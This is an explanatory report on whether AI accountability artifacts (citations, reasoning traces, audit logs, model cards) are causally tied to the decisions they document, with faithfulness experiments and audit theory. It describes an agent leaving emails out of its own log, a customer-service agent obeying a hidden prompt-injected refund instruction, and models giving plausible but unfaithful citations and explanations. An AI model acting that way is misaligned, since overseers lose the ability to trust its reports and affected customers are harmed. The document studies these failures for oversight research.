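# When accountability artifacts are produced separately from the decisions they claim to document

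## Citations, traces, explanations, logs and model cards as evidence of how a decision was made

AI systems and the companies that build them produce a lot of material meant to show how a decision was made. A chatbot attaches citations to its answers, a coding assistant leaves a log, and a developer publishes a document about the tests it ran before releasing a model. An accountability artifact is any such material that an overseer receives as evidence of how a decision was made. It can be well formed and true in every sentence, yet come from a different process than the one that made the decision.

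*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. A user asks for the capital of Germany. The software searches a collection of documents and gives the model two pages, one stating that the capital is Berlin and the other praising Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first page. It may have read the answer there, or it may have known the answer already and then looked for a page that agreed. Settling on an answer first and then attaching a source or reason that fits it is called post-rationalization. The citation looks the same and supports the answer in both cases, so a reader can't tell from it whether the model got the answer from the page.

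The model in this example is a language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage piece by piece. Its numerical parameters store what it learned in training. With retrieval, software also finds documents relevant to the question and gives them to the model along with the question. A fact in the answer can therefore come from the parameters or the documents, but a citation can only point to the documents.

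### The five artifacts

A citation links a statement to a document that should support it. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its final answer. A self-explanation is a model's own account of why it gave an answer, and the model usually writes it after the answer. (Wallat and colleagues use the word more widely, and count traces and some citations as self-explanations too.)

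Audit logs matter most for agents. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by acting. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) describes an agent's run as a sequence of model calls, retrievals and tool calls that ends in a decision. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, runs the model, passes its tool calls to the environment and usually writes the log. At the end, the agent often writes a work report for its user, which is also a self-explanation because it summarizes what the agent did over the whole task and whether it succeeded.

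A model card describes a model's training, evaluation, intended use and limits, and a system card does the same for a deployed system. The decision behind a card is a human one, the developer's choice to release the model based on certain tests.

| Artifact | Who writes it | When | Decision in question | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | The model, or a separate attribution tool | With the answer or after it | What to state in the answer | Users checking the answer |
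| Reasoning trace | The model | Before the answer, or between tool calls | The answer or action that follows | Developers and monitors, human or automated |
| Self-explanation, including work reports | The model | Usually after the answer or task | The answer, or the agent's handling of the task | Users and people whom the decision affects |
| Audit log | Usually the harness | As each step happens | The agent's actions | Auditors, incident investigators, regulators |
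| Model card or system card | The developer | Around the time of release | The release of the model on the strength of certain tests | Customers, regulators, outside researchers |

The table simplifies practice, where many overseers, for instance, never see a raw reasoning trace. *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, states that no setting returns one. A different model writes a summary of the reasoning, and on many Claude models even the summary is off by default. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ranks what an overseer might see from nearest to the computation to farthest: activity inside the network, the raw trace, a processed trace such as a summary, and the explanation in the user interface. The paper warns that a summary can lose the hedging and backtracking that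 a monitor would need and add coherence that the original lacked, but its experiments cover only internal activity and raw traces.

Log entries also vary in how they are produced, even within a single log. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* lists inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors as typical contents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks agent developers for more, including reasoning traces that cover rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on decisions. A tool call has to pass through the harness, which can record it as it happens. There is no such checkpoint for a document's influence on a decision, so unless someone measures that influence, the entry will rest on whatever the model wrote about itself.

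### Accountability as answerability

The standard definition of accountability comes from the study of public administration. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences distinguishes accountability from merely providing information. He also argues that transparency is not enough, because an organisation can publish everything without any particular body examining it.

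In *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi apply this definition to AI and call it answerability. The people and firms that design, develop and deploy a system are the ones who must answer for it, so the author of an artifact is often not the party answerable for the decision. For example, a model may write the explanation for a refused loan, but the bank has to answer for the refusal. Novelli and colleagues list reporting among the goals of accountability, and they quote a description of the report as a "surrogate for" direct monitoring by the overseer. The origin of an artifact therefore matters, because a forum that could not watch the decision has to examine the artifact instead. If the artifact would have read the same whatever had happened, the forum learns nothing from it about the conduct.

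As Mahale reads the European Union's AI Act, people subject to certain high-risk decisions have had a right to an explanation since 2 August 2026, but the duty to keep logs that could support one begins only on 2 December 2027.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, also look at what people do before a model runs. They argue that the problem with an automated decision often lies in the purpose an organisation chose for the system or in its designers' assumptions, which an explanation of the model leaves out. They want records of the whole process from commissioning to consequences, including the human choices. A model card covers part of that process. They also point out that records can be missing because the people involved never thought to keep them.

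A missing record is a different problem from one produced separately from the decision. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes that an agent's tool history may show that a message was sent but not which user request authorized the recipient. The entry can be an authentic trace of the event and still lack the information the forum needs.

### Correctness, plausibility, faithfulness and monitorability

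Correctness is whether what the artifact states is true. A citation is correct if the document supports the sentence. Anyone with both pages can check that the one naming Berlin as the capital does and the night-life page does not. Plausibility is how convincing the artifact looks to a reader, whether or not it is true. A citation to the night-life page might convince someone who clicks through, sees the word "Berlin" and moves on.

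Researchers usually call causal coupling "faithfulness". An artifact is causally coupled to a decision if a different decision process would have left a different artifact. If the model took "Berlin" from the page it cites, the citation is faithful. If it recalled the answer and then found a page to match, *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls the citation "correct but unfaithful". A model can also draw on a page that does not support what it writes. Under the formal definition in Wallat and colleagues, that citation is not faithful either, because faithfulness requires support as well as causal influence.

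In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) popularized the distinction between faithful explanations, which reflect how a model reached its prediction, and plausible ones, which people find convincing. Their worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. They conclude that people cannot assess faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

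An explanation's usefulness also doesn't show that it reflects how the model made its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights convey nothing about what drove the model. The example is contrived, but any link between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right will improve users' results. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find an input where it fails.

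Monitorability is how well a given reader or monitor can detect a given behaviour from the artifact. Li and colleagues require the monitor to do better than a simple baseline on cases it has not seen before. For example, an auditor may want to know whether the model answered the Berlin question from memory. With only the answer and the citation, no auditor can beat guessing, because the text would be the same if the model had got the answer from the cited page. If the auditor also has a reasoning trace in which the model writes that it already knows the answer and needs a page to support it, a careful monitor would catch that, but a hurried one might not.

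*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests faithfulness and monitorability separately. In the faithfulness test, a predictor is given a model's answer and trace for one input and has to predict the model's answer to a similar, altered input. In the monitorability test, something is introduced that changes the model's answer, and a monitor that reads only the trace has to detect the influence. The prediction test is an indirect measure of how closely the trace is tied to the way the model reached its answer, because a trace written afterward, based on good knowledge of how the model usually behaves, would also help a predictor.

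### Three causal arrangements

An artifact can stand in three relations to a decision.

```
A step on the way:
    question --> artifact --> decision

A record left by the process:
    question --> process --> decision
                    |
                    +--> artifact

A separate process fits the artifact to the decision:
    question --> process --> decision --> other process --> artifact
```

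A reasoning trace is part of how a model reaches its answer if the model needs the trace to get there. Anthropic describes Claude's thinking this way, saying that the model works through the problem first and draws on that text for its final response. But the order is weak evidence that the model needed the trace, because it may have settled on its answer before writing any of it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that when a model's makers call it interpretable by design, the label should be treated as a claim until someone has verified it, and this rule fits reasoning traces well. Wallat and colleagues, summarising earlier experiments, note that some models rely heavily on the trace while others merely produce it after the fact.

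A log entry is a record left by the process if the harness writes it as the tool call goes through. The entry does not cause the action, but it depends on the action, because a different call would have left a different entry.

An artifact lacks coupling when a separate process writes it to fit a finished decision, which is the failure at issue here. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* (retrieval-augmented generation, or answering with the help of retrieved documents) describes a service that takes a finished text and a set of reference texts. It returns a score from 0 to 1 for how far the references support the text, along with citations for individual claims. This is a sound way to check correctness, but if a product prints those citations beside the answer, readers may mistake them for the answer's sources. The service would return the same citations for the same text even if the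 model had never seen the references. Wallat and colleagues call citations added in a second step like this unfaithful by design. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), a study of commercial research tools, finds in the research literature both methods that produce citations while the model writes and methods that add them to the finished text.

The same software can run both the process that makes the decision and the separate process that produces the artifact. In the Berlin case, a single network can recall the answer by one route and pick the citation by another. A fitted artifact does depend on the decision. If the model had answered "Bonn", it would have looked for a page about Bonn. But the citation does not depend on how the model arrived at "Berlin", so a test of coupling has to vary the route to a decision as well as the decision itself.

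A model card can also misrepresent why a model was released, even if every score in it is accurate. Suppose a developer runs its safety tests and reports the scores, but releases the model because a competitor is about to release one. If it would have released the model whatever the scores were, the card presents them as grounds for the release when they played no part in it.

Citations and explanations can misrepresent how an answer was produced without any intent to deceive. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) examines three search agents trained by reinforcement learning. All three were rewarded according to how their final answer compared with a reference answer, and one was also rewarded for steps along the search. No part of the reward depended on whether the cited passage produced the sentence, so an agent received the same reward for recalling "Berlin" as for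 reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar gap in an older design, in which an extra component learns from example explanations to write a justification for the model's output. Such training favours plausible explanations but doesn't ensure that they are faithful.

### Evidence that bears on coupling

*How Do LLMs Cite?* argues that faithfulness cannot be observed from inputs and outputs alone, so researchers have to look inside the model. This is right for a single answer but too strong for many answers, because processes that produce the same output on one input can produce different outputs on another. Suppose a model says that Germany's capital is Berlin and cites a page that says so. If that page is replaced with one that names Bonn, a model that reads its sources should tend to answer "Bonn", while a model that recalls the answer from training will still answer "Berlin" and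 may cite a different source, or cite the altered page anyway.

An intervention deliberately changes one part of a process and holds the rest fixed, to see what else changes. It needs a control condition, the same measurement without the change, to show how often the outcome would have occurred anyway. Language models often give different answers to the same question on different runs, so without a control an experimenter may mistake that variation for an effect of the change. An intervention can also change the model itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a 2018 finding that some methods for explaining neural networks produce the same explanation even after researchers replace the network's learned parameters with random ones, which means those explanations do not depend on what the network learned.

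Positive results from interventions are easier to interpret than null ones, because an unchanged outcome does not establish that the cited page or logged step had no influence. A model that did read the page about Berlin might reject an edited version that names Bonn and answer from memory instead. In Mahale's small mathematical model of an agent, a retrieval in a chain of four steps affects the outcome both directly and through a later tool call. In about one run in ten, the two effects cancel exactly, so the measured total effect is zero even though the retrieval influenced the outcome.

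Other kinds of evidence bear on coupling less directly. Measurements inside a model can show whether information from a document reached the computation behind an answer. An independent record, written by a party that the audited system does not control, can show that a log or work report is false. If the two agree on one occasion, however, the log might still have been the same had events gone differently. Audits of model cards find omissions and contradictions but rarely cover the meeting at which someone decided to release the model. Experiments on readers measure plausibility and monitorability. Failures in deployed systems and court cases show what people did when they relied on an artifact, but usually without any control condition. There is also a theoretical limit, because a record with no tie to a decision cannot support some claims about it.

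## Theory: what a record can prove when it is not tied to the decision

Suppose that an organisation makes decisions with an AI system, that 80% of them are sound, and that an overseer sees only the artifact attached to each one. The artifact is causally coupled to the decision, so a fault in the process often shows up in it. It looks in order for 95% of the sound decisions and for only 30% of the unsound ones. (All of these figures are fictional.) Bayes' rule gives the probability that a decision is sound when its artifact looks in order:

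```
        0.80 × 0.95                   0.76
---------------------------    =    --------    ≈   93%
0.80 × 0.95  +  0.20 × 0.30           0.82
```

Reading the artifact has raised the overseer's confidence that the decision was sound from 80% to about 93%. Now suppose that a separate process writes the artifact, and that it looks in order 95% of the time whether or not the decision was sound. The probability that an unsound decision has a good-looking artifact rises from 0.30 to 0.95, so the overseer's confidence should stay at 0.76 / 0.95, or exactly 80%. The harm comes when the overseer wrongly assumes that the artifact is coupled to the decision. Out of 1,000 decisions, 950 would arrive with a good-looking artifact, and the overseer would expect about 70 of those to be unsound when 190 actually are.

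The gain in the first case comes from the gap between 95% and 30%, so coupling alone does not guarantee it. A log might depend on the decision process in many ways unrelated to whether the decision was sound. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this point for reasoning traces. It considers two ideal monitors for detecting some attribute of a model's output, such as code that cheats on its tests. One reads the prompt and the trace, and the other reads only the prompt. The trace can improve accuracy by at most √(2I), where I is the mutual information between trace and attribute once the prompt is known (roughly, how much uncertainty about the attribute the trace removes). If I is zero, the trace cannot help any monitor detect the attribute.

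Anwar and colleagues also prove that a trace must carry information about the output to be useful, but that this is not enough. An explanation the model makes up afterward meets this condition, as does a trace that just contains excerpts of the answer. A statistical link between trace and answer therefore does not show that the trace led to the answer.

### When a true artifact is enough

An uncoupled citation can still be useful because it lets a reader check a fact. Someone who opens the cited page on Berlin and reads that it is the capital of Germany can confirm the answer, whether the model took it from that page or from its training. The reader is then testing the answer against the page rather than judging it by how the citation looks, and a wrong answer would probably fail that test.

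*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decisions only as far as it helps them verify the AI's recommendation, and that for a single decision this matters more than whether the explanation is faithful to the AI's reasoning. In one example, an AI system reports that a maze has a way out and draws the route. Finding a route is slow, but anyone can check whether the drawn route crosses a wall, regardless of how the system found it. Similarly, for some hard computing problems, finding a solution may take exponential time while checking one is quick.

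Few of the decisions that people want explained can be checked this way. Even in the maze, a route that crosses a wall shows only that this route is wrong, since there may be another way out. If a system predicts that a defendant will reoffend, nobody can check the prediction when it is made. Fok and Weld also accept that faithful explanations may help people debug a system or predict how it will behave on new cases.

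For example, suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant because of their postcode, and a separate program writes that their debts are too high for their income. The debts really are high, and the applicant can confirm this from their own statements. But this doesn't settle whether the bank should have refused them, whereas a page about Berlin does settle what Germany's capital is. The explanation, though true, is also a bad guide to the next application. If the applicant pays off the debts and reapplies from the same address, the model will refuse them again. A developer investigating complaints will change the debt threshold and find that it makes no difference.

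### Explanations that a dishonest provider controls

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) showed how little such an explanation proves, before language models were in wide use. In its example, a club bouncer turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. An online service can likewise refuse someone on forbidden grounds, build a second model that uses only permitted characteristics and reaches the same decision in that one case, and explain the second model instead. Many models would serve, because for a yes-or-no decision exactly half of all models that use only permitted characteristics agree with any given answer. A single explanation therefore can't expose the lie. A tester can detect it by finding two people with identical permitted characteristics but different outcomes. In an experiment on German credit data, swapping four protected characteristics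 changed the outcome in 4.25% of tests, and Le Merrer and Trédan estimated that a tester would need 160 pairs to be 99% confident of the result.

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* how to generate misleading explanations automatically. They trained a model on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, and its rate of favourable predictions differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. They then searched for short lists of rules that imitated the model but looked fairer. The best list agreed with the model on 91% of cases and had a gap of only 6 points. A follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), found that such explanations also fit people outside the group they were built for, which makes them harder to detect.

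Later work turned to cryptography. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), a provider commits to one model in advance, then proves, without revealing the model, that it correctly ran an agreed explanation algorithm on it. Each proof took up to a minute and a half for small neural networks. The method stops the provider from swapping models, but the explanation still comes from a simple approximation fitted around the decision. Audits by regulators have a similar weakness, since a provider that recognizes the test questions can change its answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues calculate in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) that two altered answers out of 400 can hide a one-point gap between groups. Their remedy makes the provider answer a much larger set without knowing which answers count, so it has to falsify more answers and is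 more likely to be caught.

### Different histories with the same records

The bouncer's trick works because two different models can produce the same decision and the same explanation. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of argument to agents' records. They build on *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which set out what an agent's records should allow an auditor to do, such as recover its actions and check them against a policy. That framework is for judging one action at a time, whereas Zhao and colleagues study claims that cover many actions, such as a firm's statement that "a person approves every external email".

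Nobody can check that statement as it stands, because it names no period, policy or records. Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. The verdict can be supported, contradicted or undecidable.

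Their proofs use a simple model. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log. It may leave out actions it took but never records one it did not take. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter their records. A verdict rule is sound if it never supports a false claim and never contradicts a true one.

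Suppose the agent sends two emails in March, both with approval. In a second version of March, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both versions, so a rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable". This is an example of the same-records lemma: if two possible histories leave the same records, and a claim is true in one and false in the other, no sound rule can decide the claim from those records.

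Contradicting a claim is much easier than supporting it. If the records show one email that needed approval, and a complete approval log contains none for it, then the claim that all such emails were approved is false, no matter how many other records are missing. Supporting the claim requires evidence that no violation went unrecorded. The audited party's own log cannot provide this, because it would look the same if one more email had been sent without approval and never logged. The auditor needs a record that the audited party does not write and that would have captured such an email.

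Signatures don't change this. A signature shows who vouched for an entry and that nobody has altered it since. In a hash chain, each entry also contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so an outsider who holds an earlier fingerprint can detect later edits. But neither method reveals an email that was never logged, because the remaining entries still verify.

### The email claim in five states

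Zhao and colleagues work through the firm's claim using records they constructed for teaching. They first rewrite the claim to say that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. The policy requires a permission from an authorization server, called a grant, that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. The rewritten claim is narrower than the original because it ignores emails without attachments and lets a person approve a batch at once. The relevant records are the agent's log, the server's log of grants and the gateway's log of deliveries.

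With only the agent's configuration, the auditor can see that the agent can email any domain and that someone set up an approval step. The auditor cannot tell whether the claim about March is true, because the configuration contains no emails.

All three records are consistent for one email. A user approved the grant at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered a file with the right fingerprint to the right recipient four seconds later. This email complied with P-7, but the claim also covers every other email.

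A second email went to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat interface, under a user's account, but the authorization server has no matching grant. If the server's log is complete, this one email is enough to disprove the claim. The user may well have clicked "confirm" and meant it, but the agent's own interface recorded that confirmation, and P-7 requires a grant from the server.

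The agent's entry for a third email names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. The grant may have existed, so the auditor can only call this email undecidable, not a violation, and report the lost log as a separate failing.

In the last state, the agent's log is signed, chained and valid, and it lists three emails, but the gateway's record lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth email outside its logged path, someone may have dropped the entry from the log, or a person may have used the account. The fourth email is undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

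The lemma is nearly self-evident once stated, and the results depend on the model's assumptions. One assumption favors the audited party, because it allows for gaps in the log but not invented entries, and real logs can contain both. In an experiment by Dai and colleagues that the chapter cites, a hash chain caught neither. The verdicts are also strict, since "undecidable" means only that no rule can be certain. An overseer who accepts a probability may still learn something from the agent's own log. If unapproved emails usually show up there, a clean log should raise confidence, as the coupled artifact does in the opening example. But the overseer has to know how often they show up, which requires comparing the log with a record that the firm does not write. Zhao and colleagues have not tested their method on a real agent.

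### Measuring what one step contributed

Even a complete set of matching records for March would show only what the agent sent and who approved it, not which part of the run made the agent send a given email. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call carried out the harmful action, but the decision one step earlier caused it. To find the step responsible, Shah restores the run to the moment before a step, lets the same model choose again, runs everything forward many times and compares the outcomes.

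There is a catch. Language models choose partly at random, so rerunning from an early step also gives every later step a new chance to go differently. Mahale therefore separates three quantities. Each is the average outcome after a step chooses again, minus the outcome of the actual run, and they differ in how they treat the later steps:

- **Marginal effect:** the later steps choose again with new randomness.
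- **Effect under fixed randomness:** the later steps choose again but reuse the random draws of the actual run, so they can respond to the changed step but not to new luck.
- **Direct effect:** the later steps repeat exactly what they did in the actual run.

Subtracting the direct effect from the effect under fixed randomness gives the mediated effect, the part that travels through later steps. Mahale tests these definitions on a chain simple enough to solve by hand:

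```
Step 1   coin flip (0 or 1)                        no influence on the outcome
Step 2   coin flip (0 or 1)                        a retrieval
Step 3   coin flip (0 or 1)                        no influence on the outcome
Step 4   copies step 2 with probability 0.9,       a tool call
         otherwise reverses it

Outcome = 0.5 × step 2  +  0.5 × step 4
```

In the actual run the steps came out as 0, 1, 1, 1, with step 4 copying step 2, so the outcome was 1.

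| Step | Marginal effect | Effect under fixed randomness | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inert | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3. Inert | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

If we flip the retrieval's coin again and let the tool call follow with new randomness, the outcome averages 0.5, which is 0.5 below the actual run. If we keep the randomness fixed instead, the tool call is certain to copy the retrieval, so the outcome is 1 or 0 with equal chance and again averages 0.5. For the direct effect, the tool call stays at 1 and the outcome is 1 or 0.5, which averages 0.75.

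Step 1 has no influence on anything, yet its marginal effect is also −0.50. Rerunning the chain from step 1 repeats the retrieval's coin flip, which can come out differently and change the outcome, and that change is attributed to step 1. Mahale proves that the two steps' marginal effects are equal on every run of this chain, so no threshold on effect size can separate the inert step from the decisive one. Holding the randomness fixed solves this, because the retrieval then keeps its original coin flip and step 1 scores exactly zero.

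In the one run in ten where the tool call reverses the retrieval, exact cancellation can hide the retrieval's influence. Suppose the retrieval was 1, the tool call 0 and the outcome 0.5. If the retrieval changes to 0 under the same randomness, the tool call becomes 1 and the outcome is still 0.5. The retrieval's effect is exactly zero, although its direct effect on the same run is −0.25. More reruns would not help, because the marginal effect on these runs is also zero.

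The effect is exactly zero only when the weights are equal, but unequal weights can also mislead. With weights of 0.4 for the retrieval and 0.6 for the tool call, the retrieval in the same run has an effect of +0.1 under fixed randomness but a direct effect of −0.2. A step can also score zero because the model makes the same choice each time it is asked to choose again, even if much depends on that choice. Mahale recommends reporting how often the choice changed alongside every effect, because a zero doesn't measure the step's effect if the choice never changed.

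The estimate of the direct effect partly reflects behaviour that the agent rarely shows, because estimating it means holding the tool call at 1 while the retrieval changes to 0, a combination the agent would produce only one time in ten.

Because later steps can choose again, Shah uses a different rule, which picks the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero. On 60 runs of the chain, this rule picked the tool call every time, while the retrieval had the largest effect under fixed randomness in 52 runs. Both answers are reasonable, since the outcome became settled at the tool call but the retrieval was the step whose own action made the difference. Anyone who reports "the step that caused the decision" therefore has to say which they mean.

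### What a log would have to contain

An ordinary log of inputs, outputs and tool calls lets an investigator put the steps of a run in order. It doesn't let anyone compute the effects in the table, and Mahale derives twelve requirements for a log that would. (By Mahale's reading, nothing in the EU AI Act asks for a record that supports this kind of replay.)

The most important requirement is to record where each random draw came from, in a form that depends only on the run, the step and the number of the repetition. Otherwise the rerun uses different draws, and the investigator measures the marginal effect without noticing. This takes no extra work if developers build it in from the start, but nobody can add it afterward. The most demanding requirement is to store the probabilities from which the model picked each word or word fragment. Once a changed step has altered the context, the same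 random draw may select a different word even if the probabilities have barely changed. In a toy vocabulary of 32 words, with a total difference of 18% between the two sets of probabilities, reusing the draw gave the same word 41% of the time. A method that uses both sets of probabilities gave the same word 82% of the time, the highest rate possible.

The log must also identify the software and hardware that ran the model. Mahale cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which one prompt, run 1,000 times at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness, produced 80 different completions. Finally, the log must preserve any outside data the tools read and mark which tools are unsafe to rerun, since replaying a refund could issue it twice.

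*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests whether replacing one action can repair a failed run, using real language models as agents. The agents work in a simulated back office for an online shop, where every tool behaves predictably. Before each test, the software repeats all the earlier actions and checks that every response matches the original byte for byte. It then replaces one action and lets the same agent continue from there five times. As a control, it does the same with the agent's original action. On 62 failed runs, the best of 13 models proposed replacements that raised the success rate 51.3 percentage points above this control. A successful repair does not necessarily identify the original cause, since a later action can sometimes undo an earlier mistake. The method also depends on returning to an earlier state, which few real offices can do on request.

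Mahale also planned a test on a deployed system but did not run it because no live regulated system was available. The test would have compared each step's causal effect with the signals monitoring tools use to rank steps, such as how long a step took or how much text it produced. The chain therefore proves that these errors are possible but does not show how common they are in practice.

### When two sources would each have been enough

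All of these methods change one step at a time, which fails when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause, a situation philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose a model doesn't know Germany's capital and retrieves two pages that both name Berlin. If an experimenter removes either page, the model still answers "Berlin" from the other. Each page has a measured effect of zero, although the answer came from the pages. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed agents, counts a step as responsible if replacing it and rerunning what follows changes the outcome. By that standard, neither page is responsible for the answer.

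Removing both pages together would reveal their influence. Shah divides the credit between them using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each part adds over every order in which the parts could be added. Whichever page is added first takes the model from no answer to "Berlin", and the second adds nothing, so each page gets half. Shah also checked the method on the opposite case, a simulated failure that happens only if two steps both go wrong. Single-step tests overstated the two steps' combined effect. The Shapley estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 out of a true total of 0.91, with almost nothing for an irrelevant third step. The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of parts. Ten retrieved pages have 1,024 possible combinations, and each needs several runs, so in practice researchers test only a sample.

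For a fact as familiar as Germany's capital, the model can also produce the answer from memory alone, and deleting pages does not remove that memory. The model will answer "Berlin" with both pages, one or neither, so even the Shapley value will be zero for each page, whether or not the model used the pages to answer.

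## Experiments on citations: planting and removing sources

A citation to a page about Berlin looks the same whether the model read the page or answered from memory, so researchers change the pages and run the model again. Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. The retrieval requirement excludes invented references, such as those in some court filings, and a reader can check support by opening the document. Causal effect is harder to establish, and in some systems a citation can meet that requirement only by luck.

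Those are the systems that add citations in a second pass, like the Google Cloud service described earlier. Some retrieve documents only after the model has written its answer, so the cited documents can't have influenced it. Others give the model documents to read but find citations by running a new search on the finished text, so any citation to a page the model used is a coincidence.

A model that writes its citations along with its answer could be citing the sources it used. Wallat and colleagues derive two predictions for a model that cites what it used. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or reach it another way. If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too. Their experiment tests the second prediction.

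### The planting test

They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The experimenter copies a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and adds it to the end of a different passage.
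3. The model answers the same question again with the altered passage in its context.
4. The experimenter checks whether the model now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

The words "Emperor penguin" at the end of an unrelated passage are not evidence about which penguin is the biggest. If the model moves its citation to that passage, Wallat and colleagues infer that it was placing the citation by matching words.

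When the researchers planted the phrase in a random passage, Command R+ cited that passage in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57% for passages the model had classified as relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. The phrase reappeared in only 63–70% of the new answers, because changing the context can also change the answer.

### A reproduction with a control

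In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave it about 500 questions from each of four collections and required it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. Three of the collections use Wikipedia passages, and the fourth, RAGTruth, uses other web text.

In one test, Khan and Bhuyan asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then added four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that mentions neither the actor nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its context.

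The original experiment had no control condition. A model might cite the altered passage even without the planted words, so Khan and Bhuyan subtract one rate from the other:

```
effect of planting  =  share citing the passage with the words planted
                       − share citing the same passage without them
```

The table gives this difference in percentage points.

| Where the words went | Natural Questions | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
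|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passage that the answer had not cited | 14.0 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 2.9 |
| Passage brought in from another question | 10.8 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Passage cited for another sentence, counting any citation of it | −15.9 | −21.1 | −18.0 | −10.4 |
| Passage cited for another sentence, counting only the copied claim | 13.0 | 13.0 | 19.7 | 10.6 |

The top row is the main result. Its control rate is zero by design, because removing the four planted words restores the original context exactly. With random sampling turned off, the model then repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that sentence. For passages from another question, the experimenters had to measure the control rate. Without planted words, the model and the agents trained from it cited such a passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

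Without the control, the negative row would have suggested widespread post-rationalization, since its rates ran from 79% to 90% before subtraction. These high rates came from the sampling rule. Khan and Bhuyan chose the passages because the answer already cited them for another sentence, and this count accepted a citation anywhere in the answer. The control rate was therefore 100%, and the rerun could only lower it. When they counted only citations attached to the copied claim, planting had an effect, though only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

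They also ran the test on the three search agents mentioned earlier, which other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. On Natural Questions, the agents followed the planted words in 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% of cases, compared with 14.0% for the original model. None improved significantly on any collection, and one, R-Search, was 3 points worse on RAGTruth. One would expect this from a reward that ignores citations. However, the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more. It also gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search as they had in training, so it could not have detected an effect that appears only when an agent chooses its own sources.

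### Why 57% is not a general rate

Later work has repeated the 57% figure without its conditions. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) writes that up to 57% of citations "in current attributed RAG systems" are post-rationalized. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) likewise report that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful. The original abstract encourages this reading because it also contains the phrase "up to 57% of the citations".

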